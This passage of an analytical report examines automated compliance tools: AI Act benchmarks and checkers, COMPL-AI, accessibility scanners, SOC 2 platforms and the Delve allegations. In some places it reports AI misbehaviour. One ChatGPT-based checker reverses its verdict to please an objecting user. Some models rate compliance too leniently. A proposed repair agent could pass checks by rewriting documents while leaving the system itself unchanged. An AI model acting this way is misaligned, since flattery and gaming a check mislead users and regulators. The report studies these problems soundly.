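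Balagopalan and colleagues trained small image and text models on both kinds of label and found the same pattern. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgments and wrongly reported violations more often. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50% to 95% of the training examples.

Participants who judged violations may have given people the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description of a dog, does harm. Lack of context doesn't seem to explain the gap, which remained when the researchers told the factual group, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school.

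Today's compliance agents don't necessarily learn from labels of this kind, and the participants were online workers judging simple rules. But an agent that splits a regulation into factual questions and combines the answers follows the same steps as the factual method. The study suggests this can make enforcement too harsh, whereas most worries about compliance drift are about checks that are too easy to pass. The two problems could occur together. An employer's software might punish staff for borderline conduct that a manager would excuse, while the employer itself passes a safety check just by producing a policy document.

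The study tested only prohibitions, but many corporate duties require a company to have something, such as adequate backups. If people give the benefit of the doubt to whoever they are judging, factual labels would be stricter for these duties too. If people instead say yes more readily to factual questions, a machine trained on their answers would too often classify backups as adequate.

### What benchmarks count as correct

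A company choosing a compliance agent needs to know how often it is right, so someone must decide the right answers. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models could judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. Real compliance documents are rarely public, so they had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional AI systems for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, with instructions to build breaches into about two thirds of the excerpts. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

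The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 excerpts. Some models were too lenient. The small model o3-mini, for example, rated 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. GPT-4o was also lenient. When Marino and colleagues asked it to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings matched the experts' less closely overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

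The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark treats the median as the correct answer, so a model that answers 5 gets the best possible score and a model that answers 1 gets the worst, even though a trained expert also answered 1. If that expert had spotted a real defect, models would score better by missing it. Some of the disagreement was not about the law, however. One expert was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and without those two the agreement rises to 0.786.

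The benchmark also tests only a company's documents, not its practices. Human assessors rely heavily on documents too, but they can also inspect code and interview staff. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might tailor their documents to get a good result from a model.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to five assistants specialized for regulation and three general-purpose systems, two of which used GPT-5.5. Only two of the five specialized assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems, so building a system for regulation does not guarantee better answers. In the harder version of the test, a simulated user replied to each answer by suggesting that it might contain invented facts, to see whether the assistant would abandon a correct answer.

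Experts wrote up to five criteria for each question, and another model, GPT-5.4, decided whether each answer met them. The way an answer is presented can sway a model judge, and fixed criteria leave less room for that, but they are still proxies for good legal advice. For example, one question is about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply and wants to use an AI system under its own brand, and an answer can meet most of the criteria for it by naming the right articles of the Act.

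The overall score also includes speed, and Virgolin and colleagues combine the measures so that a zero on any one makes the total zero. An assistant that answered every question perfectly but always took more than 100 seconds would score zero. They chose this because they consider such a slow assistant unusable, but a vendor that optimized for the score would have a reason to cut short the careful reasoning that hard questions need.

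In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose a design for fully automating compliance. A program called the Inspector would look for breaches in an AI system, and another called the Mechanic would repair them by changing the system's data, code, model or documentation. The two would alternate until the Inspector found no breach. To measure how well this works, Marino and Lane propose a benchmark of complete copies of AI systems, including their data, code and logs, with human experts deciding which ones comply. This benchmark would not rely on documents as AIReg-Bench does.

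Marino and Lane acknowledge that their plan works only if software can encode compliance and researchers can measure it against an "objective ground truth". They write that real gray areas would threaten the whole approach, and the disagreement among AIReg-Bench's experts suggests that such areas exist. A benchmark could record the full range of expert opinion and reward a model for identifying where experts would be divided. The problem is harder for the Mechanic, because it needs a stopping point. For a duty such as "appropriate" security, choosing that point means deciding what the law requires.

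The loop could also encourage shortcuts. Marino and Lane want the Mechanic to keep costs down, and rewriting a document is usually cheaper than retraining a model. If the Inspector gave too much weight to documents, the cheapest repair that passed might leave the AI system unchanged. They suggest that an outside auditor or regulator could run the Inspector. That would stop the developer from weakening it, but the Mechanic could still learn what it accepts.

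### Whether a literal reader beats an inconsistent one

Human judgment is a poor standard of comparison if people are inconsistent enough. In the car accident case, judges followed the law about half the time. In the war crimes case, three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran also discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, in which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. But the law there told judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, and few laws have a single measurable aim.

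Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was not a better judge than the human judges, because it decided like the students and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. This argument is weaker for compliance than for courts. Judges help develop the law, and the public may benefit when they depart from a rule that would produce an absurd result, but a company mainly needs to know in advance what it has to do. Departing from the letter of a law also doesn't always serve its purpose. The judges who avoided the cap seem to have followed their own sense of justice rather than the purpose of the rules about which state's law applies.

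A stronger objection to the literal reader is that it repeats its mistakes. Human inspectors might miss a third of all security failings at random, while an agent catches every login failing but misses every patching failing. If both failings are equally common, the inspectors catch 67% and the agent catches 50%. If login failings are four times as common, the agent does better, catching 80%. But companies would learn what it checks, as they did in several of the natural experiments, and fix their logins first. The remaining failings would increasingly be ones the agent misses. With the inspectors, a company that neglected patching would always risk being caught.

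Consistency is therefore most valuable when the check covers nearly everything that matters, as it would if Casey and Niblett's machine-written commands worked. When it covers less, having people review a random sample of the agent's decisions could preserve some of the uncertainty that makes companies careful. Posner and Saran similarly suggest that AI could settle low-stakes court disputes that need only a mechanical application of rules, and human judges could review the results.

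### What changes inside a company

An experimenter decides what a model sees, but in a company, the people whose work the model will judge often decide. They might give it the regulation and its history, or only a checklist someone made from the regulation years ago. A model that can weigh a rule's purpose has little chance to do so if it gets only a checklist that leaves the purpose out. Finding out what tools on the market cover requires auditing them.

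A company could revise its documents until they pass, even if the agent checking them has a low error rate. Suppose an agent catches 90% of deficient files on a benchmark and wrongly passes the rest. If a company submits ten slightly different drafts of a deficient file, and the agent's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 65%. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the company to keep every result, including the failures.

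None of these experiments included the people who would use a model's answers, so they can't show whether an agent would cause effort drift or meaning drift. A good agent could even improve staff's understanding of a rule by explaining why a parrot can be as much of a problem as a dog.

A company with many branches could test this by giving the agent to half of them, chosen at random. After a year, inspectors who don't know which branches have the agent could visit every branch without warning, and researchers could ask staff what they think the law requires. The researchers could also give some agents the full regulation and others only the checklist, to test whether a model's ability to understand a rule's purpose affects how the company behaves.

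## Audits of what automated compliance tools check

Researchers audit a compliance tool by listing what a law requires and marking which parts the tool checks. The European Union's AI Act is a useful first example because small companies without a specialist lawyer can use free online checkers to learn what it requires of them. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as detecting employees' emotions at work, and permits "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, under strict conditions. Customer service chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are machines, and spam filters face few requirements.

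### Twelve checkers for the AI Act

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, searched for these tools as a software developer might, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and kept the 12 that were public, popular and up to date with the final text of the Act, and that assessed a user's system rather than just describing the law. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and the European Commission runs another.

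Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires. In six of these, each answer determines the next question, while the other two use the same questions for everyone. Two tools are chatbots, and two are technical tools that examine an AI model's test results or its documentation.

The researchers wrote fact sheets for six AI systems: an emotion detector for workplaces, a program that screens job applications, an online shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model offered to other developers, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. They entered each system into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also compared the questions and outputs of all 12 tools with 18 articles of the Act. The table lists some of these articles and the number of tools that cover each one.

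| What the article concerns | Branching questionnaires (6) | Fixed questionnaires (2) | Chatbots (2) | Technical tools (2) | All (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (5) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| High-risk classification (6) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk management (9) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Data governance (10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Technical documentation (11) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
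| Record-keeping (12) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Information for users of the system (13) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Human oversight (14) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (15) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Impact on fundamental rights (27) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Ten tools cover prohibited practices and ten cover high-risk classification. Only four or five tools cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which set out the requirements for high-risk systems. None of the branching questionnaires covers any of these seven articles, although four mention Article 16, which lists a provider's obligations in general terms.

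### Duties that need evidence

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A questionnaire for classifying it has to cover what the software is for, who uses it and whether it is on the European market. The company knows the answers, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so a few questions lead to the right category.

Article 10 requires the data behind the software to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The company may not know whether its data meets this requirement until someone examines it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which depends partly on whether recruiters have the time and authority to overrule a ranking. A questionnaire can cover both duties, but the answers will show only whether the company believes it complies.

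One of the fixed questionnaires does ask about Articles 9 to 14. It produces by far the longest reports, gives the user a compliance score, and is one of only two questionnaires without a disclaimer. Tao and colleagues did not see any of the 12 tools check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from them.

The counts of four and five are therefore generous, because they include this questionnaire and both chatbots, which can discuss almost any article if the user asks. Only the two technical tools specialize in examining evidence, and they don't classify systems. A company that wanted both classification and an examination of evidence would need two tools and have to work out for itself how their results relate.

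The gap may also reflect the tools' limited purpose. A tool offered as a risk classifier only needs to name the category, and a company that learns its software is high-risk may then hire a lawyer. Tao and colleagues also studied only free services, the kind a small company would find by searching online. The expensive compliance platforms a bank would buy may cover more.

The reports gave users some reason for caution. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with roughly 13% to 23% in linguistic studies of scientific and other text. Tao and colleagues count this as a weakness because users want to know whether they comply. But a report with so many hedges is harder to mistake for proof of compliance, and six of the eight questionnaires also carried disclaimers. The reports were less helpful about what to do next. Of 220 sentences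 containing words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction, and most of these named a legal duty without explaining how to fulfill it.

Some tools were too strict. The Act's ban on real-time biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, concerns police use in public places. One checker labeled a system as prohibited if the user selected "real-time biometric identification", regardless of who used it or where. To continue, the user had to falsely deny using the technology. Another checker avoided this problem by specifying police use in public places in its question. Breaking a rule into simple questions made it stricter than the law, as with the factual labels that Balagopalan and colleagues studied.

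Software with direct access to an AI system can check more of the later duties. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 into 43 criteria that a program can test. It reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labor. This supports Ohm's prediction that automation will free experts for other work, although the comparison covered only two AI systems. The designers also published every threshold and proxy they chose, so that others can dispute them. They acknowledge that their eight measures of fairness will miss other kinds of bias.

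### The two checkers that used AI

Only the two chatbots used AI, and one of them mostly followed a script. The other was a custom version of ChatGPT called EU AI Act Insight. In one conversation it wrongly told the user that a system was prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues describe this as an attempt to please the user.

The second answer was better, so the objection did no harm in this case. A company whose system really is prohibited would have an even stronger reason to object, and one conversation can't show whether the chatbot would then keep its answer the same. Virgolin and colleagues' test is a better way to find out, because its simulated user questioned every answer.

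The chatbot's answer also depended on the model behind it. Given the same prompt, it misclassified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Better models may therefore fix such errors, but a company that saved its result from the older model wouldn't know the answer had changed unless it asked again. Most of the 12 tools are much simpler than a compliance agent, so the study can't show how much of the Act such an agent would cover.

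### Turning the Act into test scores

COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools, tests a language model and reports how well it does on the Act's principles. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) built it at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, and describe the process in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They translated six principles set out in the Act into technical requirements, then looked for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure each requirement. According to *VERA* (2026), which describes a dashboard for such results, COMPL-AI connects 12 of its 18 technical requirements to benchmarks.

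Some of the tests closely match the law. The Act requires AI systems to let people know they are dealing with a machine, so COMPL-AI asks a model 74 questions about whether it is human and counts how often it says no. Other tests are much narrower than the legal duties they are meant to check. The Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. Guldimann and colleagues had no good way to test this in a language model, so they measured its calibration, which is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. A recruiter could have a perfectly calibrated model and still not understand why it ranked one applicant above another.

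COMPL-AI has no test for the principle of human oversight. Guldimann and colleagues reasoned that the principle concerns how people use a system rather than the model inside it. That is sensible, but it means a model can get an excellent overall score without anyone checking whether people can control the product built on it. Tao and colleagues nevertheless list COMPL-AI among the tools that cover Article 14 on human oversight. Guldimann and colleagues do cite that article in connection with the confidence test.

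Guldimann and colleagues ran the tests on 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They scored each requirement from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. Every model scored 1 on privacy because the test for memorized personal information found none. Without access to the training data, the researchers had to guess which people's information to look for. They had the same difficulty with copyrighted books and call both tests largely ineffective.

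These scores still count toward the average. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, scored 0.84 overall, and Llama 2-7B, one of the two worst, scored 0.72. Leaving out the principle that covers privacy and copyright lowers their scores to 0.80 and 0.65. A test that can't detect a problem therefore raises every model's score, and it helps the weakest models most. The researchers also excluded any benchmark they could not run from the average, so missing results don't lower a model's score either.

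COMPL-AI also revealed problems that other tests had missed. The Act requires AI-generated text to carry a marker that machines can detect, and all 12 models scored 0 on this requirement because none had one built in. Two models that did well on tests of general ability did badly on some other requirements, such as resisting attacks. Guldimann and colleagues expect the Act to make developers give more attention to these neglected qualities. This would be like rewarding both kinds of work in the two-task example.

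A low score is better evidence than a high one. If simple attacks succeed against a model in a test, the model probably has a real weakness, while a model that passes may still have weaknesses the test doesn't cover. Guldimann and colleagues warn that the scores can't establish compliance, and COMPL-AI is not one of the official standards that give companies a legal presumption of compliance. LatticeFlow AI was less careful in its marketing piece *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*, which presents low benchmark scores as gaps in compliance with the Act. A reader could easily conclude that a model without such gaps complies.

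### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act, and a code of practice describes the risks they should assess. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how many of these risks existing benchmarks measure. They used a language model to decide which capabilities or tendencies each of 194,955 benchmark questions tested. The questions came from six benchmarks, five of which appear often in developers' own reports. The model agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

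On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model states falsehoods, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. Some questions counted toward both figures. Only 31 questions in the collection concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

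The largest numbers overstate how much the benchmarks cover. More than 88,000 of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and medicine. The classifier counted them because a model that answers wrongly has stated something false, although the cause may only be a lack of subject knowledge. Prandi and colleagues then combined several categories to estimate how well the benchmarks cover each of the code's main risks. Their estimate for harmful manipulation was 88.2%, because they counted every question about falsehoods or bias toward it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

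The small numbers may exaggerate the gap. Prandi and colleagues' own survey of developers' reports shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used biological risk tests from SecureBio. The study excluded these tests, along with the specialized and often confidential evaluations that developers commission from organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. The finding of zero therefore applies only to six general benchmarks.

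It is unsurprising that most of these benchmarks don't check compliance with the code, since they weren't designed to. The danger is that a developer could truthfully report that its model had answered more than 100,000 safety-related questions, even if the developer had never tested it for loss of human control. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators also ask for other evidence, such as the results of experts trying to make a model misbehave.

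### Decades of practice on websites

Automatic checkers for websites are older and simpler. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) describe what a website needs so that people with disabilities can use it, broken down into criteria that a tester can judge one at a time. A traditional checker scans a page's code for violations. It can detect whether an image has a written description for blind visitors, but not whether "photo" adequately describes a map to the nearest hospital.

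Automated accessibility checkers cover few of the WCAG criteria but detect a larger share of actual failures. *InterA11y* (2026) cites Fischer and colleagues' finding that widely used checkers together cover only one sixth of the criteria, and He and colleagues' finding that the checker WAVE covers 13 of 86. *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites independent analyses which estimate that traditional scanners reliably detect about 30% to 57% of the failures on real websites.

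Both results can be right, because some failures are much more common than others. If the 13 criteria that WAVE covers accounted for half of all failures, a checker that covers 15% of the criteria could find 50% of the failures. Vendors will prefer to cite the share of failures found. That share also depends on how thoroughly people searched for the remaining failures, because a failure that nobody noticed isn't in the total.

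Neither number measures how much a failure matters. Suppose an online shop has 49 images without descriptions and a payment button that works only with a mouse. A checker that flags the images but misses the button detects 98% of the failures, but a customer who can't use a mouse still can't buy anything.

Some checkers are narrow on purpose. A tool that reports only clear violations wastes less of a developer's time on false alarms, but it doesn't report problems that take judgment to identify. Developers could reasonably prefer such a tool, provided they know that a report with no errors doesn't rule out those problems.

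Newer tools can check much more. WCAG 2.2 added a criterion against making people enter the same information twice, which a scanner that looks at one page at a time can't test. *Flow-A11y* describes a way of testing whole sequences of pages, and *InterA11y* uses AI agents that interact with a site. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) describes a system with AI agents for 39 of the 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1's two lower levels, A and AA. It distinguishes the criteria that have an agent from those on which the agents have demonstrably found failures. This distinction would change Tao and colleagues' table, which counts a chatbot as covering cybersecurity if it can talk about the subject.

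Even a tool that checked every WCAG criterion perfectly would miss some barriers, because a website can meet them all and still be exhausting to use. Automatic checks approximate WCAG conformance, which itself only approximates whether people can use the site. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* cites research with blind web users as a reason to study the problems people experience as well as the guidelines.

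### The accessiBe case

The American company accessiBe sold accessWidget, an AI-powered plug-in that it said could make any website comply with WCAG. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. According to its complaint, accessWidget had failed to fix basic parts of some websites, such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting reviews as independent without disclosing its ties to the reviewers.

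The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the final order, which the FTC approved in April 2025, accessiBe had to pay $1 million. It may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence.

AccessiBe acted as professionals do in Edelman's theory, but a federal agency rejected its claim, which is evidence against official drift. The agency's order concerns what accessiBe tells its customers and does not establish how much they relied on the product.

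### Whether users neglect the rest

The audits show that many tools check the parts of a law that are easy to check. They don't show that companies therefore neglect the other parts, because no audit followed a company before and after it began using a tool. Tao and colleagues warn that checkers may create a "false sense of compliance", but they tested the tools and did not study anyone who relied on them. The 344,000 visits to the most popular checker show interest, but some of the visitors may have been lawyers, students or companies starting a thorough review.

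*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports ten expert interviews and a survey of 15 people about AI tools for complying with the Act. Many respondents were interested in using such tools to draft requirements and improve documentation. They also wanted clear sources and human oversight, and they expected compliance to take more effort as more of the Act came into force. People who thought a good report from a tool was enough would probably not ask for sources and oversight. But the study is small, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are when a deadline approaches.

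AccessiBe's customers come closest to a real case of neglect. Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* reports that the promise of an inexpensive solution attracted many businesses to automated accessibility tools. According to Fredrikson, scores of companies that used accessiBe have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. Some presumably believed the plug-in had solved the problem.

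Whether this was drift depends on what the companies would otherwise have done. A small shop that had never thought about accessibility and then spent $490 on a plug-in may have improved its website slightly. A retailer that stopped paying people with disabilities to test its website when it bought the plug-in would be a clear example of effort drift. Neither the FTC's account nor the lawsuits show how many customers were of each kind. The lawsuits also can't show how common the problem was, because they cover only websites that someone found faulty.

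Accessibility would be a good subject for a proper study because anyone can visit a website and archives keep old versions of many. Researchers could find sites that began using an automatic checker on a known date and match them with similar sites that didn't. People with disabilities could then try to complete the same tasks on versions from before and after that date. If barriers the checker can't detect became more common on the sites that adopted it, relative to the others, that would be evidence of effort drift, while a relative decrease would support Ohm.

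A similar study of the AI Act's high-risk duties will have to wait. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. A company that does nothing about Articles 9 to 15 today may be waiting for the deadline, regardless of a checker's results. Researchers who want to measure drift later could use the delay to record how much companies already spend on examining their data and overseeing their systems.

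## A case report: security reports produced with compliance software

Audits of compliance tools leave out the people who buy the tools and those who rely on the results. Both groups are involved in a dispute over SOC 2 reports that divided American accountants and software vendors in 2026. In these reports, an accountant examines how a service company, such as a payroll processor or cloud provider, protects its customers' data. Compliance software has made the reports much faster to produce, and some accountants think the examinations have become shallower.

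### What the accountant examines

A business that sends its payroll data to a supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's security, so it often requires a SOC 2 report in the contract. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for the examinations behind these reports. The supplier describes its system and lists its controls, the measures it takes to protect data. An independent accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion on whether they are suitable and work.

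Suppose a supplier says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. The accountant might pick 25 people who left in the past six months and check when the supplier closed each account. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report would list them as exceptions, and customers could decide how much they matter.

A Type II SOC 2 report covers how controls worked over a period. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) points out that even a sound Type II report covers only specific controls during that period and was never a guarantee of security. SOC 2 reports were therefore a proxy for security long before anyone automated them. Chio runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, so he has an interest in persuading customers not to rely on the report alone.

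### From screenshots to dashboards

Before compliance platforms, a supplier might send its accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. The platforms can replace much of this work. The supplier connects the platform to its systems, and the software collects settings and records and shows them on a dashboard. The platform may also supply template policies for the supplier to adapt. The accountant examines the collected evidence and writes the opinion. Most platform vendors are not accounting firms and can't give an opinion, so some refer their clients to firms that can.

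The software can improve the evidence. Suppose 4 of a supplier's 200 accounts lack multi-factor login. An accountant who checks 25 accounts at random has a 58% chance of missing all four, while software that reads every account would find them. The hackers in the Advanced case got in through an account that lacked multi-factor login.

Vendors argue that their tools also make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. A small supplier that could never afford the older kind of examination might now have its security tested for the first time. Some vendors have changed the accountant's role. According to *Thoropass*, a promotional profile by YesPress, the company owns an accounting firm and assigns an auditor on the first day, and customers have reported finishing up to 60% faster. If the time saved was previously spent collecting screenshots, the examination may be just as thorough,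 as Ohm's argument about cheap compliance would suggest.

But the dashboard shows only the systems connected to the software. If a supplier has two login systems and connects only one, every account on the dashboard could have multi-factor login while half of the supplier's accounts lack it. Maner CPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* describes a December 2022 AICPA alert, which warned that accountants might rely too much on SOC 2 tools without testing whether the tools worked and gave complete and accurate information.

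### Pressure to finish quickly

By early 2026 there were dozens of vendors, and some promised "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) notes that SOC 2 examinations never use that word. An accountant gives an opinion on particular controls, while "compliant" suggests that the supplier has met some overall requirement. The advertising is a small sign of meaning drift in how vendors talk, but it doesn't show what suppliers believe.

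Accountants told the magazine that this marketing put them under pressure to cut corners. They worried that a few small firms could sign large numbers of reports, and that some would take a client's word on matters that needed testing. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said "you can compare any five" such reports and find them identical except for the client's logo.

The multitask model would predict something like this. If customers ask only whether a report exists, a supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough one. The vendor then has a reason to refer clients to accountants who finish quickly. An accountant who spends an extra week on a supplier's unusual risks earns no more and may lose the next referral.

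The critics have interests of their own. Several work for firms that compete with the cheaper services, and the AICPA publishes the magazine. They also don't count the poor reports or compare current reports with those from before the platforms. An accountant working by hand can copy last year's tests too, so some of the shallow work may predate the software.

### The profession's response

The AICPA first addressed the business arrangements. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), published in April, explains how the AICPA's ethics code applies to accountants who work with tool vendors. An accountant's independence may suffer if one vendor supplies most of the accountant's clients, sets the deadline or controls the examination fee. Some contracts require the accountant to pay the vendor for access to evidence, which could prevent a proper examination. Accountants are also responsible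 for misleading advertising they leave to a vendor, and promises such as a "100% pass rate" may break the code. If safeguards can't remove a serious threat to independence, the accountant must refuse or abandon the work.

In May the AICPA addressed the examinations themselves through the peer reviews it oversees, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a sample of its work. Reviewers already had to include SOC 2 engagements (individual examinations) when a firm performs them. But a reviewer who reads one file can't tell whether the firm copied it from another client's. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers should now ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether it finishes examinations unreasonably fast.

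If they see warning signs, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the accountant has not responded to each client's own risks. The AICPA treats such engagements as "nonconforming", meaning they break professional standards in an important way. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality or pay for an outside review of its completed work.

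A sample of five reports will usually catch a firm that copies most of its work. If a firm reuses the same testing in half of its engagements, a random sample of five has an 81% chance of including at least two copies. The chance falls to 26% if the firm does so in only a fifth of them. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing engagements that finished suspiciously fast.

Similarity between reports is itself a proxy for poor judgment, however. Two small companies that use the same cloud service in the same way may need many of the same tests. A language model could write five differently worded risk assessments even if no one had assessed the risks. As such models spread, the reviewers' other questions, about timelines and whether the work fits the client, therefore become more important. For example, a reviewer could ask why the accountant tested 25 accounts at one company and 60 at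 another.

The AICPA planned to begin contacting the leaders of scheduled peer reviews on June 1, 2026, to help them choose engagements and decide which ones were nonconforming. The share found nonconforming would be much better evidence than the complaints in the February article, but the public may see only some of the results. According to Secureframe, a compliance software vendor, a firm can choose whether to publish its full peer review results.

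### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American startup that sells compliance software and advertised AI that could make companies compliant in days. On March 19, 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused it in *Delve* of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. The writer claimed to work for one of those clients and to have investigated with people from several others. The accusations drew on the group's experience of the product and on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports.

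DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and searched them for particular passages. One awkward sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them. The search shows only that these reports shared that sentence, although Chio describes them as nearly identical. DeepDelver separately alleges that almost everything else also came from a template.

Whether shared text is suspicious depends on who was supposed to write it.

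| Part of the report | Who should write it | Allegation about Delve's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the controls | Accountant | Delve wrote the same conclusion for every client in advance |
| Statement that the report is accurate | Supplier, often from a template | The supplier added only a signature |
| Description of the system | Supplier | The supplier added a short description and two diagrams to shared text |
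| Tests and results | Accountant | All 259 Type II reports had the same ones |

The sentence about security software comes from the description of the system, where a supplier can reasonably start from a template. The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that the accountant could not test how the supplier deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. Even if each supplier had a 99% chance of keeping every customer during the period covered, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be about two in a million. All 259 reports also stated that there had been no significant changes in key staff.

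The sentences very probably came from a template, but that does not prove that anyone issued a false report. Delve's chief executive told clients the leaked files were drafts. A placeholder in a draft does no harm if the accountant later runs the test and replaces it with the real result. DeepDelver alleges that accountants signed the template text without genuine checks. An investigator would need the final reports and the accountants' working papers to settle this.

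According to DeepDelver's account of using the product, the client's public security page listed a full set of protections, including some the client never put in place, before the client had done any work. The platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not happened and ten default risks to accept as the company's risk assessment. Delve allegedly marked training, background checks and device security as complete for employees who had done none of them.

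Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors issue the final opinions and that clients can choose their own auditor. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes it as saying, "We have never signed an audit report". Unless the accountants who signed the reports did their own testing, this does not answer the charge that Delve acted as the auditor.

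In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologized and said that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. The company offered clients free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that interacted with audits. It also made clearer that its templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments were only starting points. But Kaushik called the posts a mix of fabrication and selective evidence, and said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretenses and stolen company data. The changes suggest that Delve saw real weaknesses in its process, but they do not amount to an admission of fraud. How someone obtained the files has little bearing on whether their contents are genuine.

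The accuser soon published more alleged evidence, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about ‘fake compliance’*. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed in April that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. The split was a business decision, not a finding about the reports. On May 21, Chio wrote that the allegations were still unproven.

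The allegations against Delve have also reached a federal court in Texas. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes a proposed class action against Delve, the maker of LiteLLM (a widely used software library) and the recruiting company Mercor. In March, hackers released versions of LiteLLM containing malicious code, and Mercor was among the companies affected. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. The complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, the same number that DeepDelver examined, so the complaint may not be independent evidence. LiteLLM's maker has since left Delve for another platform. The complaint treats this as an implicit admission that Delve's certifications were inadequate, but a company might also leave because its customers no longer trust Delve's name.

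Even if the plaintiffs prove that LiteLLM's report was false, that would not show that the report caused the breach. The hackers got in by taking over the credentials that LiteLLM's maker used to publish its software, and a genuine examination might have missed that weakness.

### Fraud or drift

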